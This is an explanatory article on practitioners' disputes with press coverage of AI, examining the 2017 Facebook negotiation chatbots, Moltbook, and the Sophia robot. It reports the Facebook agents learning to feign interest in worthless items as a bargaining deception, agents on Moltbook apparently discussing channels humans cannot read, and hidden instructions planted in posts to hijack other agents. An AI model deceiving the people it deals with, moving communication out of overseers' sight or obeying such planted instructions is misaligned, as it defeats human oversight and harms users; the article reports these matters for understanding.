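# r/MachineLearning and press coverage of AI: Facebook's chatbots, Sophia and Tay

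## What is r/MachineLearning, and why did practitioners object to press coverage of AI?

r/MachineLearning is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who build and study machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. "Practitioner" here means anyone who does such work, in a university, in a company or alone. Practitioners have complained for years that newspapers and websites describe their field badly. Among the stories they disputed are those of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016; of two Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a secret language; and of Sophia, a talking robot with a human face to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. The quarrel bears on a larger matter, because the same outlets also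 carry warnings that AI systems may escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Somebody who distrusts a newspaper on chatbots may distrust it on catastrophe too.

### The forum and its members

Reddit consists of many communities called subreddits, each with its own rules, according to *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Members post text or links to other sites, and other members comment on the posts and vote them up or down. On r/MachineLearning, a tag at the start of the title marks the type of post, R for a research paper and D for a discussion. Unpaid moderators remove or retag posts that ignore the format, and they limit self-promotion to occasional threads set aside for it, according to *r/MachineLearning*, a commercial blog post by AI Expert Network.

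The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, has an entry titled *About r/MachineLearning* that reproduces the forum's own description, which mostly directs people to other subreddits. It sends beginners to r/learnmachinelearning, people with career questions to r/cscareerquestions, and anyone who wants to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, to r/singularity. A scarcity of AGI discussion on r/MachineLearning would therefore be weak evidence that its members dismiss the idea.

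The Hive Index puts the membership at about 3.1 million in late 2026. Its yearly figures must be gains, because they add up to that total. Adding them in order gives roughly 70,000 members at the end of 2016, 180,000 a year later and 1.5 million at the end of 2020. (The directory lists nothing for 2021 and 2022, and the 1.3 million it shows for 2023 probably covers all three years.) Growth has since slowed to between 5,000 and 8,000 new members a month. An undated count of 3,010,376 in a second directory, Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, is consistent with these figures. The forum therefore had perhaps a twentieth of its present membership, or less, when the Tay and Facebook stories broke. Its members' views of the press at that time are a poor guide to the views of the three million who subscribe now. Subscribing is also free and isn't evidence of anyone's occupation.

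Researchers have mostly studied the forum's posts in bulk, together with posts from other subreddits. For *Tweeting AI* (2017), Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati collected 2,550 threads from r/MachineLearning, r/artificial and r/datascience, dating from November 2016 to March 2017. A little over half the posts were questions. The most popular post, with 4,196 votes, was an invitation from the Google Brain team to ask it about machine learning. The study classes 72.1% of the posts as technical, but the shares it lists for the technical topics add up to about 62%, and some of those topics are about consciousness and the future of intelligence. It also reports that no post had any downvotes, which is hard to believe of a sample drawn partly from Reddit's "controversial" listing. The study does not distinguish experts from other people among its 5,382 users, so it cannot show what practitioners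 in particular thought.

Later work is even less helpful. r/MachineLearning is not among the ten subreddits with the most comments in Qi and colleagues' 2022–23 sample, but this may mean little because their search terms included "AI" and "ChatGPT" but not "machine learning". *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) pools five days of the forum's posts with posts from five other subreddits as a baseline for studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

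Access to Reddit's data has also become harder. In June 2023, moderators closed nearly 7,200 subreddits to protest Reddit's decision to charge some outside apps for access to its data (Morris, 2023, *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, *Fortune*). A post on the question-and-answer site Codidact, apparently from about that time, mentions r/MachineLearning among the protesters. According to the notes to *Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset about the protest, the new prices made this type of data collection unaffordable for researchers without outside funding.

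Reddit also blocks automated research tools, so this description of the forum relies on studies, directories and reporting, not on a direct reading of its threads. These sources can show the forum's size and what its moderators allow, but not what most members thought of a particular newspaper story. Even a full archive would reflect the views of an unrepresentative group. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a different subreddit, cites earlier findings that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. A named researcher's public attack on the press is one practitioner's opinion and can't show what the forum as a whole thought.

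### Lipton's complaint

One such opinion, *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, is the fullest early statement of the case against the press. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University, published it in March 2017 on Approximately Correct, a blog he had founded.

The argument starts with public demand. People were searching Google for machine learning nearly five times as often as five years earlier. Lipton thought advances in computer vision and speech recognition justified much of the attention, but interest had spread far beyond the small group with a concrete sense of what the field could do, to readers who knew something important was happening but not what it was. As a student blogging for KDnuggets, a data science site, Lipton had found that articles on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural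 networks) drew about ten times as many readers as other data science stories, other things being equal. This is one writer's experience of one site, but if the pattern holds more widely, writers can gain readers by covering deep learning whether or not they understand it.

Lipton also blamed a shortage of qualified writers. He argued that few academics had the interest or talent to write for the public, and few journalists had the technical skill to report the research accurately, so opportunists filled the gap. His main example was a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd about the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the prospect of an AI apocalypse.

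The essay has less detail on the press's mistakes than its reputation might suggest, because it introduces a planned series in which the press was to have its own post. According to the outline for that post, journalists commonly confused real technology with fictional technology and offered expert opinions without having the expertise. They also overstated how much brains resemble neural networks, which are programs made of many simple adjustable units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Lipton gave no count of articles to show how often any of this happened, and one of the blog's readers complained about the lack of numbers.

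Lipton was just as critical of the experts the media chose. In Lipton's view, widely circulated lists of "AI influencers", including IBM's, consisted mostly of people with no discernible contribution to AI. To compare experts with the general public on Twitter, Manikonda and colleagues used the 30 people on an "AI Influencers 2017" list from IBM's Watson team as their experts. The list includes established researchers, such as Alec Radford and Murray Shanahan, but also Musk and an account called The CyberCode Twins. The finding that experts wrote more negatively about AI than other users did therefore depends on how well that list represents experts.

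Lipton argued that cartoonish accounts of string theory do little harm, but bad reporting on machine learning matters more because the technology might affect people's jobs and freedom of speech in the near future. If voters and politicians cannot understand it, a democracy cannot regulate it sensibly or manage its economic effects. When asked for specifics in the comments, Lipton (recognisable by the style of the replies) said that people worried about sentient machines and overlooked discrimination by algorithms, unemployment, and recommendation systems designed only to maximise clicks.

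### Objections and replies

The trade site InfoQ covered Lipton's blog essay within weeks, in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017). It partly excused reporters on the grounds that many machine-learning methods use probability theory and many-dimensional spaces, which nobody can explain to an average reader in the length of a news item. Readers of Lipton's blog were less sure that reporters had done anything that needed excusing.

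One of them accused Lipton of exaggerating the problem. This reader wrote that mainstream journalists already distinguish consistently between narrow AI, built for particular tasks, and general AI, and that no other distinction is necessary. Lipton disagreed, replying that there was far more misinformation than good coverage. Lipton did praise the reporting of Jack Clark, formerly of Bloomberg and by then at OpenAI, and Katyanna Quach of *The Register*, and said Cade Metz of *Wired* was improving. Lipton thought such reporters were rare because anyone who understands the techniques well enough to report on them can earn an enormous salary by using them. Neither side measured how much coverage was misleading. Even if the reader was right about journalists, though, the defence seems inadequate, since a reporter can keep narrow and general AI separate and still describe a narrow system as a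 little brain.

A more troublesome objection is that every field gets this treatment. A commenter from another profession wrote that most journalists are generalists, that law, medicine and economics fare no better, and that AI researchers were complaining only because coverage had recently grown large enough for them to notice. The education technologist Stephen Downes wrote similarly on his own site that Lipton's list would be familiar to people in any branch of technology. Lipton does not seem to have answered this objection in the thread. The comparison with string theory answers it only partly, because medicine and economics affect readers' lives at least as much as machine learning does. But even if AI was treated no worse than other fields, the coverage could still have been inaccurate.

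Others blamed the researchers. One commenter noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had described the computations inside them as "thoughts", and argued that vanity and perhaps greed in academia caused the press's failures. Lipton accepted much of this, having watched academics who were careful in their papers go on to found startups with names and graphics that evoked brains, but thought the press still had a duty to get to the truth. Another commenter, who had left AI research years before, told the younger generation to stop whining, since their predecessors had earned the field its reputation by promising chess champions and universal translators that they did not deliver. Lipton replied that hype helps researchers in the short run, through high salaries and new jobs, but harms the public.

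By 2018 the worry had partly shifted to the field's own prospects, a concern Lipton had set aside the year before. In a *Guardian* essay that year, which John Naughton excerpted on his blog in *The unhinged discourse around AI*, Oscar Schwartz described Lipton's frustration as coverage of the Facebook chatbots went from "interesting-ish research" to "sensationalized crap". Schwartz reported that a growing number of researchers felt the same way and feared that unrealistic expectations would threaten the field's progress and the responsible use of the technology.

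Gary Marcus (2019), in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, raised both the concern and the charge against researchers. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, compared hype to overfishing because each exaggeration benefits whoever makes it, but eventually investors and governments feel cheated and everyone loses funding. His examples are more specific than Lipton's. *The Economist* had published an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and called the answers "unedited", though the journalist had picked each one from five candidates. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the interview on Twitter and later posted a correction, but people shared the original tweet about 75 times as often. OpenAI had also publicised a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, in a way that led many viewers to think the system had learned to solve the puzzle. It had learned only to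 handle the cube, while a conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out the moves.

These are still errors of fact, whatever AI has achieved since. Marcus's forecasts have held up less well. Three years before the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that machines able to hold a natural conversation were still a long way off.

### What studies of AI news found

Lipton and Marcus argued from examples, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2022) were more systematic. For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they read over 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into a checklist.

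Several items closely match Lipton's outline, including comparing AI with human intelligence, attributing agency to software, and illustrating articles with humanoid robots when no robot is involved. Much of the list, though, concerns flattery, in which reporters treat company spokespeople as neutral, reuse the wording of press releases, play down the human labour behind a product, and leave its limitations to the end or cast those who raise them as "skeptics". Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in a single 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a product for schools that closed in May 2022. The feature relied almost entirely on company sources and gave little credit to the teachers whose work kept the system running. They found nine problems in a CNN story about AI and medical diagnosis. Its headline suggested that AI might match specialists, but the article buried the underlying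 study's finding that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices.

The checklist shows that these faults occur in prominent outlets, but not how often. Most AI stories may be bad, or two researchers may have collected many unrepresentative examples.

Larger surveys of news coverage come closer to settling that, and they complicate the practitioners' case. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, reviews several of them in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A 2018 study of British media led by J. Scott Brennen found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from academia. Canadian researchers found that established media treated AI more as business news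 than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that coverage was mostly positive and took an economic angle.

Nielsen cites Lipton's outburst in the *Guardian* and says that many computer scientists and technologists in private companies echo it in conversation. Several describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Nielsen grants that such articles exist, but the research he reviews suggests that journalists too readily accept the industry's claims about what AI can do now and what it will do later. That largely supports Lipton's complaint about credulity. It does not support the view that the press is out to frighten people, at least for the years before ChatGPT, from which most of the studies date. Early work on British headlines about generative AI, which produces text and images,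 found that they swung between promised solutions to society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

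## Did Facebook shut down chatbots because they invented a language?

Facebook's researchers stopped some experiments in 2017 after two chatbots drifted from ordinary English, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. The project continued. Within weeks, many headlines described this as an emergency shutdown of chatbots their makers no longer understood.

### The experiment

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech wanted to train programs to bargain. Two agents, programs that act towards a goal, exchanged messages to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own hidden values for the objects, which added up to ten points for the whole pool. One agent might get three points for each ball while the other got none. When either agent signalled a deal, each separately recorded who was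 to get what. Both scored zero if their records differed or if they gave up, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

The researchers first collected examples of people doing this by hiring American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues, reached a deal in about 80% of them and averaged six points.

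The first stage of training was supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The model learned to predict the human dialogues word by word, given the objects and their values. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily when bargaining, because it copied what people tended to write regardless of its own score.

Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards results regardless of the behaviour that produced them. In self-play, copies of the model negotiated with each other, and training adjusted the model according to the points it won. The team also added a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent generated ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might go after each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

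The agent with both improvements beat the purely supervised model by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, but only 57% of these negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the supervised model. Many people chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. The agent's average was slightly below the 4.7 that the supervised model got against people, so it outscored its partners partly by leaving both sides with less. Facebook's announcement was more positive, describing a model that "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome".

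Some agents also feigned interest in an object that was worth nothing to them, and later "conceded" it in exchange for something valuable. Lewis and colleagues described this as learning to deceive without anyone designing the agents to do so. This finding is arguably more interesting to a reader worried about AI than the odd English, but it got much less attention.

### Why the agents drifted from English

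In early training runs, the researchers let both agents learn from their practice negotiations, and both moved away from human language. This problem, known as language drift, happens when training rewards only success at a task. The published results came from a later version of the training that included a fix.

Training rewarded the agent for its score, whether or not its words formed an English sentence. After each practice dialogue, training strengthened or weakened every word the agent had produced in proportion to γ^(T−t) × (r − μ), where r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The researchers set γ at 0.95, so later words counted for slightly more. If the average is 6 and the agent scores 8, its final word gets a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2.

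In the exchange that later became famous, an agent labelled Bob wrote "i can i i everything else". The other agent, Alice, answered "balls have zero to me to me" and went on until "to me" had appeared eight times. If Bob's extra "i" first appeared by chance in a negotiation that went well, training would make it more likely to appear again. Alice's model was learning too, so it could come to treat the number of "i"s as a sign of how much Bob was claiming. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes a simpler comparison from Dhruv Batra, a Georgia Tech researcher who worked on the project while visiting Facebook. If somebody says "the" five times, a listener can take it as a request for five copies of an item.

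*Facebook's AI Invents New Language. End Times?* (dkasenberg, 2017), a post on a personal blog about AI, has a good analogy for why it takes two learners for the language to drift. Two people who have picked up some Vietnamese from songs, without knowing what the words mean, practise haggling with each other. One says something garbled, the other doesn't notice, and the first gets the spatula they wanted. The garbled phrase seems to have worked, so that person uses it again. After thousands of rounds, both are good at haggling, but they aren't speaking Vietnamese.

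To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze one model after supervised learning and continued training only the other. A model that has learned only from human messages is unlikely to respond usefully to "to me" repeated eight times, so strange wording no longer earned a higher reward. They also gave the learning model one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

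This worked well enough for the agents to converse with people, most of whom didn't realise they were dealing with a machine, but it did not remove the drift completely. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Slides for a talk by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, titled *Deal of No Deal?*, list divergence from human language among the method's drawbacks. They also include a stalemate in readable English, with both agents demanding the hats.

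### How the story spread

The idea of an invented language came from Facebook. The company said in its announcement of 14 June 2017 that the researchers had kept one model fixed because otherwise the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". The explanation was one sentence near the end of a long post about bargaining, and Fortune (2017) covered the work that day as a story about negotiation.

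In an article that Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted on 16 June, Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* called the corresponding passage in the researchers' report "a buried line" that offered "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Three days later, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) described an "entirely new language" but added that it was mostly gibberish. LaFrance published the exchange between Bob and Alice on 20 June, in a follow-up that survives as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The June stories exaggerated the finding, but LaFrance correctly reported that the researchers had adjusted their model so that people could follow the conversation.

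On 14 July Co.Design, a site belonging to the magazine *Fast Company*, published a longer article by Mark Wilson. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), a timeline for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, credits Wilson's article with introducing the exchange, although *The Atlantic* had printed it more than three weeks earlier. Wilson added interviews with Batra and Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, and a more dramatic framing, with a headline asking whether humans should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted the article's line "Then they stopped it" about the researchers' response. The line was accurate and the article gave the reason, but it is easy to misread without that explanation.

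The article also wrongly described Lewis and colleagues' set-up as a "generative adversarial network", a method in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the real thing. At least one later debunking repeated the error.

The story then became linked to a public argument about AI risk. On 15 July Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential threat. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that Musk's warning and the chatbots were both among the month's biggest stories.

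By 28 July, press reports were saying that the AI had been shut down. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* has an alarming headline, but the text is fairly sober. It explains that the bots were not rewarded for using English and says there is not enough evidence to tell whether such languages are a threat. EEJournal (2017), an electronics site, summarised the article in three sentences under the same headline and added that the researchers had shut the system down because of "concerns we could lose control of AI". Neither Facebook's announcement nor the paper gives any such reason.

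The story then spread quickly from outlet to outlet. Sneha traced most of the Indian coverage to the news agency IANS. IANS relied on a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr story from the day before. By then the Bob and Alice exchange was appearing alongside Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The researchers had changed their set-up before they published in mid-June, at least six weeks before these headlines, but IANS placed the incident a few days after the row between Musk and Zuckerberg.

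The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and one claiming that Facebook had killed the program "because English was slow". *The Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". A British tabloid quoted a robotics professor who warned that similar technology in military robots "could be lethal".

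### Corrections and replies

Corrections began almost as soon as the worst headlines appeared. On 31 July, McKay (2017) wrote in Gizmodo's *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* that Facebook had ended the bots' conversation because it wanted them to talk to people. McKay compared the way the story spread to a game of telephone. The Next Web published *Facebook's AI creating its own language is nothing to be afraid of* (2017) on 2 August, six weeks after its own story about the "entirely new language".

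The Independent rewrote its story, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each other* (2017). Kirkpatrick (2017) shared the article on the robotics site Robohub on 31 July with its original opening, which said that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". The current version begins with Facebook abandoning an experiment. A note at the end explains that the programs were not doing the work required and that nobody had acted out of fear. The newspaper kept the headline, though, which is all that many people read.

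Batra replied on Facebook on 31 July, according to Sneha, or on 1 August, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), which quotes the post at length. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and declined to link to particular articles for fear of prompting more quotations out of context. The post said that agents trying to solve a task often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, and that researchers had for decades been publishing work on agents that invent languages. Batra added that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI, because otherwise every researcher who stops a job on a computer has shut down AI.

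Lewis gave Snopes much the same answer: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." But Lewis also said that when the bots stopped using English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. When BOOM asked Wilson whether Facebook had shut the bots down, Wilson said that it had reprogrammed them, which probably meant switching them off for a moment, and that "literalism is difficult" here. That seems fair. Newspapers exaggerated an ordinary event when they wrote "shut down", but the panic that some reported did not happen.

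No published study or news report seems to describe how r/MachineLearning reacted. A few practitioners commented individually, most extensively dkasenberg in a post of 30 July, which called the coverage irresponsible for presenting "a run-of-the-mill failure of machine learning" as a profound new ability. But dkasenberg wrongly believed that Facebook had released no detailed description of the system, although the paper had been public for about six weeks, and wrongly accepted news reports that Facebook had turned the project off. dkasenberg guessed the cause of the drift correctly but concluded that mixing in human dialogues had failed to fix it, when this was part of the fix.

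The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* included comments from two other researchers, one of them Zachary Lipton, who had complained about AI journalism a few months earlier. Lipton found the work interesting but said that the programs were statistical models, "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He partly blamed large corporate laboratories, which aggressively promoted their results in articles that looked like journalism but made little effort to be objective. Facebook's announcement rather supports this, since the company credited the bots with the ability to "think intelligently about what to say". A reporter who repeated that phrase would have been anthropomorphizing the bots, or describing them as if they had human minds, but in Facebook's own words.

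### Was the output gibberish?

Some debunkers went too far the other way. *The Register* wrote that the bots "started spewing nonsense" until somebody found and fixed a software bug. The paper mentions no bug. The program behaved according to its reward, which was incomplete. "Nonsense" is also doubtful. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like Bob and Alice's sometimes still ended in a successful deal. Since mismatched records earned nothing, both agents must have recorded the same division in those cases. Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language", and that it was neither important nor particularly surprising.

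The evidence for a working code is weak, however. The spokesperson gave no success rate. A deal doesn't prove that the messages carried information either, because two agents that train together could fall into a habit, such as always giving one of them the hats, and agree without communicating. Scrambling the messages and checking whether the agents still reach deals would test this, but Lewis and colleagues reported no such test. They had no reason to study a side effect they were trying to remove.

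The transcript is ambiguous. Bob's messages vary from turn to turn, as they would if the number of times "i" appears meant something, but Alice's hardly change. Alice repeats "to me" seven or eight times in every message, in a task where no pool had more than seven objects, and usually breaks off in the middle of the phrase. That looks more like a model stuck in a loop than like counting. The messages also seem too long to fit the popular explanation that the bots had found a more efficient shorthand. Alice's are about twenty words long, while the people in the dataset averaged fewer than eight words a turn. Several articles confidently printed translations such as "I'll have three and you have everything else", but these are guesses about one half of the conversation.

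Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed the system in a Language Log post on 20 June, before the panic began. In *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he accepted that it was reasonable to call the system a language, as people do with the ones and zeros of machine language. He thought it was probably not much like a human language, because nothing suggested that it had similar word, phrase and sentence structures, but there was too little information to be sure. He also called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and doubted that it would leave any descendants.

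### Moltbook

Press coverage in early 2026 raised a similar alarm about Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, after some agents appeared to discuss encrypted channels that humans could not read. One site reported that an AI had called on others to invent a secret language. Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

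Batra, by then a co-founder of the AI agent company Yutori, told *Fortune*, "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Batra thinks people want to find intention and agency in things that have a reasonable mechanical explanation.

Facebook's agents changed their wording because training rewarded them for deals, but that doesn't explain the posts on Moltbook. The agents there run on large language models, which learn mostly by predicting human-written text. Their training had finished before they posted anything, so nothing that happened on the site could reinforce a private code. Kahn's more likely explanation is that the models have learned from so much science fiction and so many Reddit conversations that a request for a private channel is the kind of thing a bot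 would write on a forum for bots. The training text probably also included coverage of the 2017 experiment, which led Batra to call the posts "an echo of an echo of an echo".

Some of the posts may not have come from agents acting on their own. A researcher who investigated the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication linked two of them to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist. Moltbook's real dangers were more ordinary security problems. According to Kahn, one analysis found hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents in 2.6% of posts, and the security company Wiz discovered an exposed database with 1.5 million access keys. The agents could also act on their users' computers, so an agent that was only imitating a plot might still do damage.

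Kahn thought agents might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow if developers relied much more on reinforcement learning and had agents learn continuously while working together. Similar codes had already emerged in several experiments besides Facebook's. Kahn treated this as a matter for the future, arguing that reinforcement learning plays only a small part in training current models. That probably understates its role. Developers already use it heavily for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one such model mixed languages in its written reasoning. Unlike Facebook's chatbots in 2017, the model was not communicating with another agent, but its language drifted for a similar reason. Its training rewarded correct answers but did not reward keeping to one language.

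## What could Sophia and Tay do, and what did the press get wrong about them?

Facebook's chatbots generated their own sentences, though garbled ones. Human writers wrote most of what the robot Sophia said in public, but its publicity often suggested otherwise. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a harder case because it did post racist messages, and people dispute why.

### How Sophia worked

Hanson Robotics, a small company in Hong Kong, first switched Sophia on in February 2016 and showed it to the public a month later at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. The company's founder, David Hanson, trained as an artist and once sculpted for Disney. *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) is an insider's account of the robot. Riccio, a theatre director and professor, began writing characters for Hanson's robots in 2005 and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019.

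More than 30 small motors, many attached to the inside of the face, moved Sophia's soft artificial skin, which Hanson had patented. Cameras in the eyes and chest tracked people's faces, and by 2019 the software could recognise about 30 individuals and greet them by name. When somebody spoke, the robot sent the sound to Google's servers, which transcribed it without capitals or punctuation. The speech recognition often failed on long sentences and non-American accents. A dialogue program then searched the text for keywords and picked a reply, usually one that the company's writers had prepared.

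The writers planned for these failures. While the software searched, the robot ran through programmed head and face movements that made it look thoughtful. They also gave the character a backstory in which it was only a few years old and "still learning", so audiences would find its mistakes endearing.

Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, openly described the software in a 2018 blog post. Goertzel wrote that the team had used three systems to control Sophia:

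- a "timeline editor", which played a script
- a chatbot, which chose among many templates according to context and occasionally took a reply from the web or generated one partly at random
- OpenCog, a research program meant as a step towards artificial general intelligence

Most of Sophia's public appearances used the script or the chatbot. OpenCog ran some conversations as early as 2016, with help from statistical models of Philip K. Dick's novels, but it wasn't stable enough to control the robot in real time until 2018, when Sophia was already famous.

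Sophia's speeches were scripted, as were some interviews for which the company had the questions in advance. In other interviews, the chatbot usually chose the words. Quartz reported in November 2017 that it had probably done so on *The Tonight Show* with Jimmy Fallon. People wrote the jokes, though the chatbot might choose when to deliver them. According to Riccio, about 90% of Sophia's events were scripted at first, and later ones mixed scripts with the chatbot.

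Experts who had read the published code told Quartz that "a chatbot with a face" was probably the best description of Sophia. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, thought Sophia's main contribution was to make many human-like components work together, though others had built better versions of each.

Hanson Robotics gives a much more flattering account in its own FAQ, dated 2023. It says that Sophia converses autonomously most of the time, learns from every mistake and "knows when to use the appropriate expressions without being programmed". The company also says there that a technician moderates the mix of script and AI in prepared speeches, and that an operator usually travels with the robot. The claim about expressions is also hard to reconcile with Riccio's account of writers inserting facial movements into the dialogue of earlier robots, a method that became the template for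 later ones.

### "Destroy humans" and Saudi citizenship

In March 2016 the television channel CNBC filmed Hanson asking Sophia whether it wanted to destroy humans. Sophia said it did, and smiled. The clip drew millions of views. Riccio writes that Audrey Brown, one of the character's first writers, wrote this and similar lines to attract media attention. Riccio was not on the staff when Brown wrote them, but later worked with the same writing team and had no obvious reason to make the robot look less clever.

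Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to “Destroy All Humans”* said the reply "really highlights the android's intelligence". If Riccio is right, the reply reflected Audrey Brown's intelligence rather than the android's.

Reporters were still using the line a year and a half later. A *Business Insider* journalist, in an interview republished by the World Economic Forum (2017), wanted to find out whether Sophia still hoped to kill everyone. The journalist was careful to report that unplanned questions got answers "ranging in quality from impressive to nonsensical", and that the robot's eyebrows and eyelids moved out of step. A *Business Insider* slideshow was less careful, saying that the software stored pieces of conversation and tried to follow the discussion "to produce live answers in real-time".

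On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. Korosec (2017), in *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot*, reported this for *Fortune* as a world first. Riccio says that the government never defined the citizenship and that it had no legal status or value beyond publicity. On the same day, Saudi officials also announced Neom, a $500 billion development in which they expected robots to outnumber people.

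The announcement surprised Hanson Robotics too. The company's female writers objected to an honour from a country that restricted women's rights, and lobbied the company to give it back. The company kept it, and Riccio connects that decision with the prospect of Saudi investment. Hanson Robotics still advertises "the world's first robot citizen" on its *Sophia* page.

The day after Korosec's report, *Fortune* published a sceptical commentary by Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) titled *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*.

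### LeCun against Goertzel

The best-known attack came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. On 4 January 2018 he shared a *Business Insider* interview with Sophia on Twitter and wrote that it was to AI "as prestidigitation [conjuring] is to real magic". He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", names that all imply an impressive front with little behind it. According to The Daily Dot, the tweet continued: "In other words, it's complete bullsh*t (pardon my French)." It ended by addressing the outlet's technology brand: "Tech Insider: you are complicit in this scam."

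In a Facebook post later that month, LeCun called Sophia a "mechanically sophisticated" puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". LeCun thought the public's comments showed that many people were being deceived.

Neither of LeCun's posts about Sophia, as The Daily Dot quotes them, contains the word "sham", though people often say he called the robot that. GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* has a similar problem, because the phrase in quotation marks seems to join a word from the tweet to one from the later post.

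In *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, Ghosh reports Goertzel's reply to *Business Insider*. Goertzel denied ever having presented Sophia as close to human-level intelligence. He said that people enjoyed relating to the robot as a character even after being told that it didn't understand them, and that the critics were probably jealous of the attention. He also thought Facebook was a poor judge because it had used machine learning to put Russian fake news on everyone's pages, a claim Ghosh called "something of an exaggeration". Ghosh's article mistakenly names SingularityNET, another company that Goertzel ran, as Sophia's creator.

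Facebook's conduct in an election has no bearing on how Sophia worked. Goertzel argued more convincingly that LeCun was applying a double standard by calling only Facebook's and Google's AI real, since everything at those companies was narrow AI, as Sophia's software was. Facebook had also talked up its own negotiating bots.

But Goertzel's denial applies only to himself. On *The Tonight Show*, Fallon asked whether Sophia was basically alive, and Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." An undated advertisement from a booking agency, London Speaker Bureau Asia, says that Sophia "possesses superhuman intelligence". Hanson Robotics' page about the robot, written in Sophia's voice, says that no AI is nearly as smart as a human, but also that Sophia may have "a rudimentary form of consciousness". The company had a financial reason to keep people impressed. Riccio says that Sophia earned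 $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial.

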